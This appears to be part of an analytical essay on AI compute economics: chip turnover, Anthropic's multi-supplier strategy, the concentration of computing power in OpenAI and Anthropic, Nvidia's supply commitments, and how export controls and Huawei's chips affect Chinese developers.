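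Part of the explanation may be technical. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* argues that the site's mixture of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok, xAI's model, and better suited to inference. When chips work in step during training, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. But xAI had already trained Grok-3 on 100,000 H100s, so at most the mixture kept it from using the whole site for one run. If xAI had had enough customers, it could also have used the chips for inference, as Anthropic now does.

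xAI was losing staff too. More than 50 researchers and engineers left in the months after the takeover, The Standard reports, including some who worked on the infrastructure for building new frontier models. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* takes its title from the name Musk gave an engineering group chat in August 2026. In November, the president of SpaceX's AI division told employees that the company was falling behind Anthropic.

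Fast turnover helped xAI obtain frontier hardware within about two years, but xAI could not get customers or researchers that way. It is still in the race, however. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2, so the company rented out its oldest site and kept newer chips for its own frontier model. Musk called the lease a short-term deal and wrote, "We might need it back at some point."

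The rent also helps pay for new chips. Anthropic later expanded its agreements with SpaceX, and its payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Google's contract adds $920 million a month, so together they would bring in about $12 billion a quarter before running costs. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The two contracts could cover nearly three-quarters of spending at that rate.

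The chip shortage therefore made xAI's entry much less risky. A challenger whose models sell poorly can rent its hardware to a competitor, as long as rents stay high. In a glut, it would still have to repay its loans but would have little income. Even in 2026, SpaceX's position was not secure, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in early 2027. Renting to a rival also gives that rival the computing power it needs to pull further ahead.

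### Anthropic's use of several chip families

A developer that can use only Nvidia's chips has to compete for them with almost everyone else. Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which gave it a supply of chips that most rivals could not use. Amazon's Indiana campus supplied about 40% of Anthropic's estimated computing power at the end of 2025.

Google became Anthropic's second large source of computing capacity. In October 2025, it agreed to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPU capacity for 2026. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* cites industry estimates that a data centre of that size costs about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. By October 2026, Anthropic was also using GPUs from AMD.

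Having several suppliers shortens the wait for better hardware and can lower costs. Mediafax quotes a person familiar with Anthropic's strategy as saying that the company gets more computing for its money than it would from a single supplier. The claim is plausible because Trainium2 and TPU v6e offer high performance per dollar, although Anthropic also pays Amazon's and Google's profit margins.

This flexibility requires extra engineering. Each kind of chip needs its own kernels and testing, and a change to a model may run well on one and badly on another. Anthropic built its own software to distribute work across the four chip families, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Mediafax reports that each family handles particular kinds of work, such as training, inference or research.

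There seems to be no public figure for what it costs to support several chip families, but the potential savings on computing suggest how much a developer could afford. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, saving 1% would free about $224 million a year, enough to employ some 640 people at $350,000 each, roughly what a junior research scientist earns there. A developer that spends $100 million a year on computing would save only $1 million, enough for about three people. Supporting several chip families is therefore a good way for a large challenger to catch up with a larger leader, but it is probably too expensive for a small one.

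Fast turnover also leaves the developer with a mix of different chips. These cannot easily share one synchronized training run, so a million H100-equivalents of several kinds are less useful for the largest runs than a million identical chips. This matters less for inference, since each request can go to whichever system has room.

Anthropic also depends on suppliers that compete with it. Google develops Gemini, a direct competitor to Claude, and can decide how many TPUs to keep for itself. Partly to reduce this dependence, Anthropic has started leasing computing power at sites that other partners run, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. New chip families give challengers more choice, but the companies that design these chips are often already among the leaders.

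### Access and performance effects

Better chips also help developers that never try to match a leader's stock of chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes how the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

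As training costs fall, more developers can afford a given capability (the *access effect*), and every developer can train a better model with the same budget (the *performance effect*). Large investors therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others follow when it becomes cheap enough.

The delay is easy to calculate if budgets stay constant. If a capability costs C dollars today, a developer has a budget of B dollars, and efficiency improves by a factor e each year, the developer can afford it after

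t = ln(C/B) / ln e years

The table uses the same rates as before, 49% a year for chips and threefold a year for algorithms. In the last row, the developer's budget also grows by 70% a year.

| What improves | Delay with a tenth of the budget | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
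| Chips, algorithms and the developer's budget | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

Better chips alone would be a slow way to catch up, but adding them to algorithmic progress shortens the delay for a developer with a tenth of the budget from about 25 months to 18. The examples above suggest somewhat slower progress, with costs falling tenfold in about 21 months for the image classifier and 24 for GPT-3.

The calculation shows when a challenger reaches today's frontier, but the leader will have advanced further by then. If both budgets stay constant, the challenger remains about 18 months behind indefinitely. If the leader's budget grows by 70% a year and the challenger's does not, the delay grows by about three months every year. Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone has equal access to better chips and algorithms, which favors challengers because leaders keep many of their methods secret.

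The access effect matters more when a task has a performance ceiling, a level beyond which a better model is of little extra use to users. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the largest investors almost no advantage at that task, and others could catch up permanently. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect, because each extra dollar buys the leader only a small improvement.

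The performance effect dominates when a small improvement makes a new use possible, because only the largest investors can offer that use until costs fall. It also dominates when users need to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, because a model that is nearly as good may be worth very little to them.

Challengers therefore have the best chance in tasks that can already be done well enough, such as sorting documents, and the worst in tasks where customers always want the most capable model. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to specialize, citing finance and coding models that outperformed GPT-4 in their niche but fell far behind it overall.

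### Making up for fewer chips with better methods

A developer could also try to improve its methods faster than the leaders do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this could make up for a developer having only a tenth of a leader's computing power. Its motivating example is DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training computation, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

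Epoch AI doubts that developers with fewer chips will discover better algorithms sooner. The shortage encourages them to take risks on efficient designs, but testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can pay the most for researchers. Copying the leaders' ideas helps more, but the leaders can copy smaller developers too, especially those that publish their models. Even a developer that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run.

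The most promising method is distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an openly released model, outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used.

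The table of delays assumes that developers learn nothing from models they did not train, and distillation weakens that assumption. If distillation cut the necessary computing power to a third, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 10 months behind instead of 18. But small models can learn only so much this way. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, while one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The leaders can also restrict access to their best models, which would leave challengers learning from older ones.

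### Evidence from the disk-drive industry

The calculations so far assume that challengers will try to catch up. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied the hard-disk industry, where manufacturers competed for decades to fit more data on a disk. He found that firms behind the leader innovated most, after accounting for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms.

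A common explanation for why leaders are slower to innovate is that their new products take sales from their old ones. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year from the best disk drive and would earn $120 million from a better one. It gains only $20 million by innovating. A follower that earns $20 million and could take the lead with the same invention might gain $80 million. Igami studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms adopted an innovation later than new entrants, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to act first. The lost sales of old products explained at least 51% of that delay.

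New generations of disk drives were especially good opportunities for small firms. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* found that small firms sold their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation, but licensed them to others in mature generations, where the leaders usually stayed ahead.

*Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000), citing Lerner, reports that in the 1970s and 1980s close followers tended to catch up, while distant ones were more likely to leave the industry. *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, which covers 1965 to 1998, also found that firms just behind the leaders were more likely to innovate than the leaders, but that laggards survived longer than a winner-take-all race would suggest.

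The theoretical model in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives one reason why the distance between leader and follower could matter. In the model, past research adds to a firm's stock of knowledge and improves its chance of making a discovery. A firm with a large stock can spend less on research, so the follower eventually invests more than the leader. But when a rival's stock grows, a firm with little knowledge invests less, while a firm with a lot of knowledge invests more. Early in the race, the follower may also invest less than the leader if each addition to knowledge is more valuable than the last.

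Evidence from a later period is less favourable to followers. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, found that between 2005 and 2010, firms with above-average drive capacity increased it by more each quarter than other firms did. For desktop drives, the leaders' average increase was 124 gigabytes, compared with 99 for the others. Measuring in gigabytes favours leaders, since the same percentage gain adds more gigabytes to a larger drive, and the results varied so much that the desktop difference could be due to chance. But the number of manufacturers fell from ten to three in about a decade, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left were technological laggards.

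Lerner's result applies best to the companies that design chips, such as AMD and Amazon, which are trying to take sales from Nvidia. The effect may be weaker even for them, because Lerner found a smaller effect among firms that made drives for their own use, as Google and Meta do with many of their chips.

It applies less to companies that buy chips. In a shortage, customers want both old and new chips, so a leader that installs Rubins loses little or no income from its Blackwells and has as much reason to buy as a challenger does. Only in a glut would a company with many older chips have a reason to hold back, since more supply would lower the rents on all the chips it already owned. A newcomer would have no older chips to lose income on, but its new chips would also earn less.

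The effect is probably weak for AI models too. A leading developer's new model takes sales from its old one, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released main models every two to three months, so they do not seem to be delaying releases to protect sales of earlier ones.

People who leave an AI company to start another can also take what they learned about training models, but not the company's chips. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI and had to find chips elsewhere. Similarly, about a quarter of the firms that entered the disk-drive industry over a 20-year period were founded by people who had worked for existing manufacturers and brought technical knowledge with them.

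## Why fast turnover can keep leaders ahead

When most of a company's computing power comes from recent purchases, the company that can currently spend the most gains the most. That could be a wealthy challenger, but it could also be a developer that is already ahead. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their share of the world's chips, and fast turnover sped this up.

A company's share of the world's stock is a weighted average of its share a year earlier and its share of the chips added since. If the world's stock multiplies by g in a year,

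new share = (1/g) × old share + (1 − 1/g) × share of additions

The faster the stock grows, the less a company's initial share of it matters. The table tracks two companies that together start with 18% of the world's stock, roughly the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, and then get half of everything added. It assumes world spending on chips grows by 70% a year.

| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Share after one year | After two years | After three years |
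|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 39% | 43% |
| 49% | 37% | 45% | 48% |
| 100% | 41% | 47% | 49% |

A newcomer that bought half of all new chips would approach a 50% share in the same way. Turnover therefore favours the largest buyer, whether or not it was ahead before.

### From better models to more chips

The leaders can often pay more because a better model earns more from the same chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put the basic cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. He said OpenAI had lost money serving GPT-4 on Hopper chips, whereas Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Some neoclouds got $40 million per megawatt for short contracts in 2026, a price that a developer earning $50 million per megawatt can afford but one earning $20 million cannot.

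Patel's figure is a maximum for chips that serve customers. Anthropic's accounts also include the chips it uses for research, and they show a smaller but still large improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. After paying the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

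High revenue also attracts investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private share sale (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). At the price IREN paid for GB300 servers, that would buy about 3.7 gigawatts of them, more than the 3.3 gigawatts OpenAI and Anthropic had together at the end of 2025. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that, given Anthropic's expansion, financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power.

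More chips let a developer train better models and serve more customers, which brings in revenue to buy more chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) adds that success also attracts talented staff. This loop helps explain why OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025.

The loop can slow down at any point. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion in October 2026, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, despite the release of GPT-6.2 (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*). A billing error that undercharged most users at launch may have held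 revenue down.

Anthropic's growth also slowed, with revenue rising by 47% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Spending on computing rose faster, so revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, had begun to push their staff towards in-house tools. Daily use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had also risen tenfold since early August.

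The loop also doesn't always favour the company with the most chips. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies calculate revenue differently, which could explain some of the gap.

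### How far the leaders' share could grow

Epoch AI gives an example of how AI computing power could become concentrated in two companies that together have 20% of the world's total. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80% within five.

This update uses newer figures. Epoch AI cites the forecasts that give the 2026 figure for OpenAI, and Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes the investor memo that gives OpenAI's later figures. Anthropic's forecasts come from *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that draws on reporting by The Information. You estimates the growth in spending.

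| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Forecast for 2026 | 5–6 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
| Forecast for 2027 | Low double digits | 9.5 gigawatts |
| Later forecast | About 30 gigawatts by 2030 | Over 15 gigawatts in 2028 |
| Yearly growth in spending on computing | 3 times | 4 times |
| Annualised revenue in late 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion |

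If both companies reach their 2026 forecasts, their combined electrical capacity will grow from 3.3 gigawatts to 10 or 11. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about a third faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. With the same improvement, the pair's computing power would grow 4.0 to 4.4 times in 2026. If the world's computing power grows 2.6 to 3 times, their share would rise from 18% to between 24% and 31%. At those rates, their share would double in 1.3 to 2.3 years, somewhat faster than in Epoch AI's illustration.

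Patel similarly said that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would bring their share of the total to about 28% by the end of the year.

Patel expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese summary of his argument, he expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. Each generation of chips provides three to five times the performance per watt of the one before, so their half of the additions would produce much more computing power than all the older chips together.

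Whether half of the chips added in 2027 could outperform all the older ones depends on how much better the new chips are. The world's operating chips probably drew about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if they were about as efficient as OpenAI's. Adding 30 gigawatts in 2026 would bring the total to 48. Half of the 2027 additions is 25 gigawatts, which at three times the performance per watt would do the work of 75 gigawatts of older chips. But for ordinary inference, a Rubin rack has only about twice the output per megawatt of a GB300 rack. At that ratio, the 25 gigawatts would do only about as much work as the 48 gigawatts of older chips.

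The two companies could hold a majority of the world's stock by the end of 2028, but they would need to make a larger share of purchases. Suppose they hold 28% at the end of 2026 and take half of everything added in 2027, and the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year. They would then hold about 42% at the end of 2027 and need about 55% of the 2028 additions to reach half.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) had predicted a similar trend but slower growth. Each year, the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold and the leading company's share would rise by half, so that company's stock would grow 3.4-fold. In 2025, the world's stock and OpenAI's both grew faster than predicted, although OpenAI's share rose by only about a third.

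Once the leaders use most of the available chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) cites expectations that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers will rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%.

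### Who gets scarce chips

During a shortage, a buyer also needs a supplier that will reserve chips for it. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said in August 2026 that demand would have let Nvidia grow by much more than 70% the following year, but supply would not. Large buyers reserve capacity long before they need it. Amazon's cloud business, for example, agreed to install two million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028.

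Anthropic's contracts show how much a developer has to promise. The table lists the largest ones it cannot cancel at will, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Partner | Hardware | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
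| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Rubin racks | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. Its commitments for computing and infrastructure came to $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. A small challenger would struggle to persuade a supplier that it could pay even a tenth of that.

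Developers that reserve too little computing capacity pay more for it later. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its plans, so it secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that these commitments were a main cause of Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, after a profit of nearly $1 billion in the second. Google's short-notice contract with SpaceX for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs costs roughly twice the spot price, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*.

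OpenAI had reserved capacity more aggressively than Anthropic. It told investors in its April 2026 memo that Anthropic's caution "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Events in the third quarter support that criticism, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it.

Reserving too much computing can be worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*, Amodei said in early 2026 that if he bought $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Anthropic has since taken on more of this risk. Tom's Hardware estimated that five of its largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity arrived. Its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so it has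 to keep growing just to pay for the chips it has reserved.

Large developers can also get early access to new hardware, as OpenAI did with the Rubin rack in Nvidia's laboratory. This lets their engineers start adapting software before most buyers have a rack.

A very large company can design its own chips, as Google, Amazon and Meta have done, and avoid much of the queue for Nvidia's. It can also save money, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. The design work costs roughly the same whether a company makes ten thousand chips or a million, so the biggest buyers save the most per chip. Companies that design their own chips still compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

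### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has to reserve its own supplies. At the end of October 2026, it had committed $390 billion to future supply and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. Three months before that, the total was $119 billion. Such commitments typically include advance payments and orders for chip manufacturing, packaging and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Most of the recent increase is for memory.

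Nvidia's revenue and gross margin imply that the products it sold in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. If costs grew by 70% a year, it would pay for a little under two years. The $390 billion probably covers a longer period than these estimates suggest, because Nvidia has not committed in advance to everything it will buy.

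These reservations make it harder for competing chip designers to expand, so developers that rely on those designers may have to wait longer for chips. Nvidia also gets lower prices because of its size. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the memory maker SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for the newest HBM in 2027, and charge AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. For a chip with 288 gigabytes, as much as a Rubin has, the difference would be about $1,700.

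The commitments are not customer orders, so Nvidia could end up with more supplies than it needs. Huang reportedly told senior executives in August that the size of the commitments worried him because large cloud companies were trying to depend less on Nvidia.

### Why suppliers want many customers

Nvidia has good reason not to sell everything to a few leaders. Its largest customers can negotiate hard, and several are developing chips that compete with its own. Sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises rose by 195% in the year to October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers rose by 71%. The first group's share of data-centre sales rose from 31% to 44%. Huang said in August that a single lab had been driving construction a year earlier but that many were doing so now, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*.

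Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies pay for its equipment. Observer reports that Nvidia has $32 billion in agreements with AI cloud companies, all conditional on those companies obtaining financing and getting the hardware running.

The shift towards smaller customers reversed slightly in the latest quarter. Sales to hyperscalers grew by 23% and sales to the other group by 18%, so the other group's share fell from about 45% to 44%.

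Even if more companies buy chips, more labs won't necessarily get to use them. Anthropic's contracts with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, are worth up to about $86 billion. Most of Nvidia's guarantees support the Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to lease space. Neoclouds give challengers more companies to rent from, but challengers still have to compete with the leaders' offers.

### Meta's chips and models

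Having many chips does not ensure a leading model. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's total, more than OpenAI rented. But Second Thoughts judged in May 2026 that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

This is partly because Meta uses much of its hardware to select posts and advertisements. The company gave frontier AI higher priority in late 2025, but its AI laboratory probably still had less computing power than OpenAI.

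Meta probably had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, so computing power alone can't explain why Anthropic's models were so much more successful. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and frequent leadership changes at Meta.

A company needs a good model and paying customers before its chips can start the loop in which revenue from models pays for more chips. Meta became one of Anthropic's largest customers, and the money it spent on Claude could pay for more of its rival's chips. xAI had a similar problem when it built Colossus 1 and then rented it to Anthropic.

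### Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery

Economists have two classic arguments about whether a leader or a newcomer will pay more for a new technology. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's old one. The disk-drive industry is an example. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that the leader may still pay more to keep a rival out.

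Suppose a leader makes $10 billion a year from its AI model, and a batch of new chips would let either the leader or a newcomer offer a better model.

| Who buys the chips | Leader's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 billion | $0 |
| The leader | $12 billion | $0 |
| The newcomer | $3 billion | $7 billion |

If the chips would otherwise stay unsold, the leader gains only $2 billion a year by buying them. The newcomer would gain $7 billion, so it has a stronger reason to invest, as Arrow argued. But if the newcomer will buy any chips the leader refuses, the leader makes $12 billion a year if it buys them and $3 billion if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $9 billion a year for the chips and outbid the newcomer. This happens whenever the leader would make more alone than the two companies would make together as competitors.

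Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies better when chips are scarce, because another company will quickly take any that a leader gives up. But their example is a patent, which one company can own outright. To keep a rival out of AI, a leader would have to buy nearly every available chip from several suppliers. Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter were $107.6 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised from its stock-market debut and private share sale combined. Other leaders would also benefit without paying. For example, Anthropic and Google would have one fewer competitor if OpenAI bought chips only to keep SpaceX from getting them.

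A shortage also weakens the motive for keeping rivals out. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so a newcomer could win many customers without much reducing Anthropic's profit. Arrow's effect is weak too, because old chips and models still earn money alongside new ones. The chips then tend to go to the developer that can earn the most from them, which is how Patel explains the leaders' growing share. A challenger with a better model could get the chips instead if it could raise the money.

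Arrow's argument would fit better in a chip glut. A leader would have more to lose from a new competitor, but it could not stop a rival from buying chips, because suppliers would have plenty to sell.

Keeping rivals out may be a bigger motive for Nvidia than for AI developers. Nvidia already leads its market, and AMD and other competitors can't use the memory and manufacturing capacity it reserves. Tom's Hardware describes these reservations as a strategy that denies competitors enough production capacity. But Nvidia says it could sell more chips than it can make, so it would have reason to reserve much of that capacity even without competitors.

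## When a competitor cannot buy the newest generation

In the cases discussed so far, a challenger with enough money could order the same new chips as the leaders. Chinese developers generally cannot, because US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022. They depend instead on older or deliberately weakened Nvidia designs, Chinese chips, and any chips they can smuggle in or rent abroad.

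### What Nvidia could sell in China

The first controls barred the A100 and H100. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that errors in the technical limits let Nvidia sell slightly modified versions, the A800 and H800, which helped DeepSeek's rise. The US government tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

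The shipment figures below come from ChinaTalk, VectorShift's notes on an Nvidia earnings call, The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth* and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

| Period | Best Nvidia data-centre chip on legal sale | Known shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | – |
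| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | About 1.5 million chips |
| April to summer 2025 | None without a licence | – |
| Summer to December 2025 | H20 | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
| January to mid-November 2026 | H200, with a licence | None by May, then $2.4 billion of Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October |
| Since 17 November 2026 | H200, with a licence | None |

The US government allowed H20 sales to China again in 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). By then the Chinese government had reportedly banned the chip over security concerns, so few buyers could purchase it. In December 2025, President Trump approved the H200, which is more powerful than any chip the controls had previously allowed. Each sale still needs a licence, the chips have to pass tests in the United States, and a 25% tariff applies.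 Sales to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips but never got permission.

The Chinese government has since held back H200 sales more than the US government has. China wants companies to rely less on US technology, and has let several large internet companies import only about 10,000 H200s each. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who say about 600,000 more are waiting in Hong Kong. Together, those chips would have nearly three times the peak speed of all the H20s sold by April 2025. But 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion at the 2025 price, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

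Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November 2026 without explaining why. In the previous quarter it had sold $2.4 billion of them there, which was about 2% of its data-centre revenue and equates to roughly 92,000 chips at the 2025 price. The Rubin chips it sold elsewhere that quarter had perhaps 18 to 27 times the total peak speed of those Hoppers.

### How a fixed chip falls behind

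A fixed export limit costs the buyer more each year because chips sold elsewhere keep improving. Suppose the permitted chip and its price stay the same, while performance per dollar improves by 49% a year for everyone else. Then

cost disadvantage after t years = initial disadvantage × 1.49ᵗ

and the disadvantage doubles every 1.7 years. The table applies this to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, when the GB300 scored 2.33 on a scale where the H100 is 1.

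| Permitted chip | Performance per dollar | GB300's advantage | Years of average progress | Gap at the end of 2027 if the limit stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | 7.3 times | 5.0 | 16 times |
| H200, before the tariff | 1.00 | 2.3 times | 2.1 | 5.2 times |

Approving the H200 therefore offset almost three years of progress, at least on paper.

Only part of the H20's sevenfold disadvantage in performance per dollar comes from chip turnover. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar because Nvidia had weakened it to meet export rules. Progress from the H100 to the GB300 widened the gap by another factor of 2.3. The gap grew quickly once Blackwell arrived, from 2.9 times in early 2024, when the comparison was with the H100, to 7.3 times with the GB300 less than two years later.

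The sevenfold figure also reflects the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the gap is a little under fivefold. It is smaller still for inference, which depends more on memory speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. Epoch AI's sales figures imply a price of about $12,000 per H20, less than half that of an H100, so the H20 may have been a bargain for a company that mainly runs finished models.

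Chinese companies also never relied on the H20 alone. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs them about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much computing power that year, mainly because they spent more. The controls probably explain some of the spending gap too, since they prevent Chinese companies from buying some chips.

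A shortage inside China can cancel the benefit of being allowed to buy a better chip. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier. At that price, an H200 offers about as much performance per dollar as the H20 did.

### Huawei's schedule and output

In September 2026, Huawei moved up its next yearly release, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. The speeds of the first two chips below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026). The speeds of the last two are estimates based on Huawei's plan to double speed with each generation.

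| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Closest Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5 | A100 (2020) |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 1.0 | H100 (2022) |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | About 4,000 | 2.0 | GB200 (late 2024) |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | About 8,000 | 4.0 | GB300 (2025) |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, its chips will stay about four years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI similarly expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. Nvidia's 8-bit speed per chip has grown about 1.9-fold a year since the first large H100 deliveries, which is close to the yearly doubling Huawei promises. Yearly releases would keep the gap from widening, but Huawei would need larger gains per release to catch up.

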